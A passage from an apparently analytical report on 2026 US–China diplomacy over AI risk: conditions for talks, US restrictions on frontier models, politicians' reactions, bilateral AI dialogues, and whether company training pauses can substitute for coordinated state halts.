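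In late August the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers took as a list of China's conditions for talks with the United States. CCTV asked for a distinction between genuine security threats and technological competition. It also argued that the United States should investigate its own companies and have third parties audit them before asking China to restrict models or disclose risks.

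By then, the United States had restricted its own companies more than Chinese ones in some respects. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic then withdrew both models from everyone for weeks. OpenAI later agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The government's rules for releasing advanced models exempted Chinese models that anyone can download.

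The Center concludes that Washington had already mostly satisfied the second Chinese condition, which seems generous. Some American states were investigating OpenAI, but the only law the Center mentions that requires independent audits is from Illinois, and those audits begin in 2028. The federal rules were secret, so Beijing could not tell how strict they were. An order that shuts foreigners out of the best American models also looks more like protecting a lead than showing restraint. The companies remained free to train new models throughout.

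Some specialists think a slowdown is the wrong subject to raise with China. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, would begin with sharing cybersecurity methods and preventing terrorists from misusing AI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment favours what he calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own AI for its own security, whatever the other does. Sheehan's approach requires no trust or treaty, but both countries would keep advancing the technology.

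### How American politicians responded

In September, President Trump dismissed the warnings as a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" House Speaker Mike Johnson said that hurried regulation would lose the race to China. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American.

After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, both he and Treasury Secretary Bessent were more willing to discuss AI safety rules, but neither would risk the American lead. At the summit, Trump had opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Afterwards he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He still repeated that whoever won the technology would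 win overall. Bessent, who in September had ruled out a pause because China would not join, said that the United States "must stay ahead".

Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded to Wang's essay by calling on lawmakers to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence. She did not want to wait until 2027. Her statement, as VOA quotes it, doesn't make the pause depend on China. Anton Leicht had expected politicians to find a domestic halt attractive because it is easier to deliver than an international agreement.

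Voters might not want the same thing. General support for a pause doesn't show whether they do, because supporters may assume that every country would stop. A pollster would have to ask supporters whether they would still want the United States to pause if China continued.

### What the governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials were discussing AI risks in the same months that Trump was dismissing those risks. The White House uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, even for ordinary AI, so its agreements about SI are not specifically about systems that surpass humans.

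| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May, Beijing | China says the two governments will hold talks on AI, but the White House doesn't confirm it |
| September, in the United States | Officials hold a dialogue on AI, the first within the two countries' trade talks |
| Late September, Washington | Trump and Xi agree to set up a channel for AI incidents, with another dialogue by November |
| 19 November, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi agree, according to Bessent, that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI |
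| 27 November | Date set for the next dialogue |

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the September dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's UDN. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. The details of the incident channel were also still unsettled when the presidents met in Shenzhen, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

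The military understanding may matter in a crisis, but it doesn't require either country to give up anything it wants in the AI race. Bessent himself called the subject separate from competition in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the summit contained the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would check compliance. On this record, the two countries can agree quickly on principles, but they have not yet tried the harder task of limiting development.

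The United States and China may be getting closer to a shared standard for testing AI models. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, also wanted the governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such a standard could later help define when a pause should begin or end, but companies could meet it without slowing their training.

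Trade disputes could also disrupt the talks. China's commerce ministry treats the talks as part of the two countries' economic consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in other countries, and two Chinese ministries objected. A few days earlier, China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) had accused Washington of contradicting itself by urging cooperation on AI while limiting exports to China. The Fudan researchers had made a similar complaint about Anthropic, which asked others to pause while it released new models.

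The dialogue also doesn't show that company pauses brought the governments together. China announced in May that it had agreed to hold talks, before Anthropic's call or any of the pauses. The Center for American Progress believes the July incidents made the talks more urgent, but if that is right, the urgency came from the incidents rather than the pauses.

### How far companies can stand in for states

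The US government could make all American AI companies stop at once, which is why their employees could ask it to do so. The United States and China have no such authority above them, so either one must stop first or they must reach an agreement and enforce it themselves.

Companies can also learn about each other more easily than governments can. People from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed the same letter, and an outside evaluator can work with several American companies. Jensen Huang, then the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in April that this kind of coordination between American and Chinese industry leaders was "glaringly missing". Altman could be fairly confident of what Amodei meant by his promise on evaluators, but Xi would have more trouble interpreting a halt by an American president.

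In some ways, a state is better placed to stop than a company. A company that halts alone may quickly lose customers, staff and investors to a competitor. The US government could halt all American companies together, so none would gain on another, and the government would not go bankrupt. No company has volunteered to stop alone, but that is weak evidence that no state could.

But states have more to fear from falling behind than companies do, because a government might expect to lose a war rather than just business. A long halt would also have economic effects that no one could observe in an 11-day pause at one company. Axios estimates that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI.

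A company could provide better evidence than these pauses did of whether competitors would follow a halt. OpenAI or Anthropic could announce a three-month halt to one kind of training, let outside evaluators confirm it, and ask named competitors to do the same. Those competitors operate under the same laws and have endorsed a coordinated slowdown, so their refusal would count against the idea that China would follow an American halt. Their agreement would be much weaker evidence about China, because they would be trusting a domestic competitor rather than a military rival.
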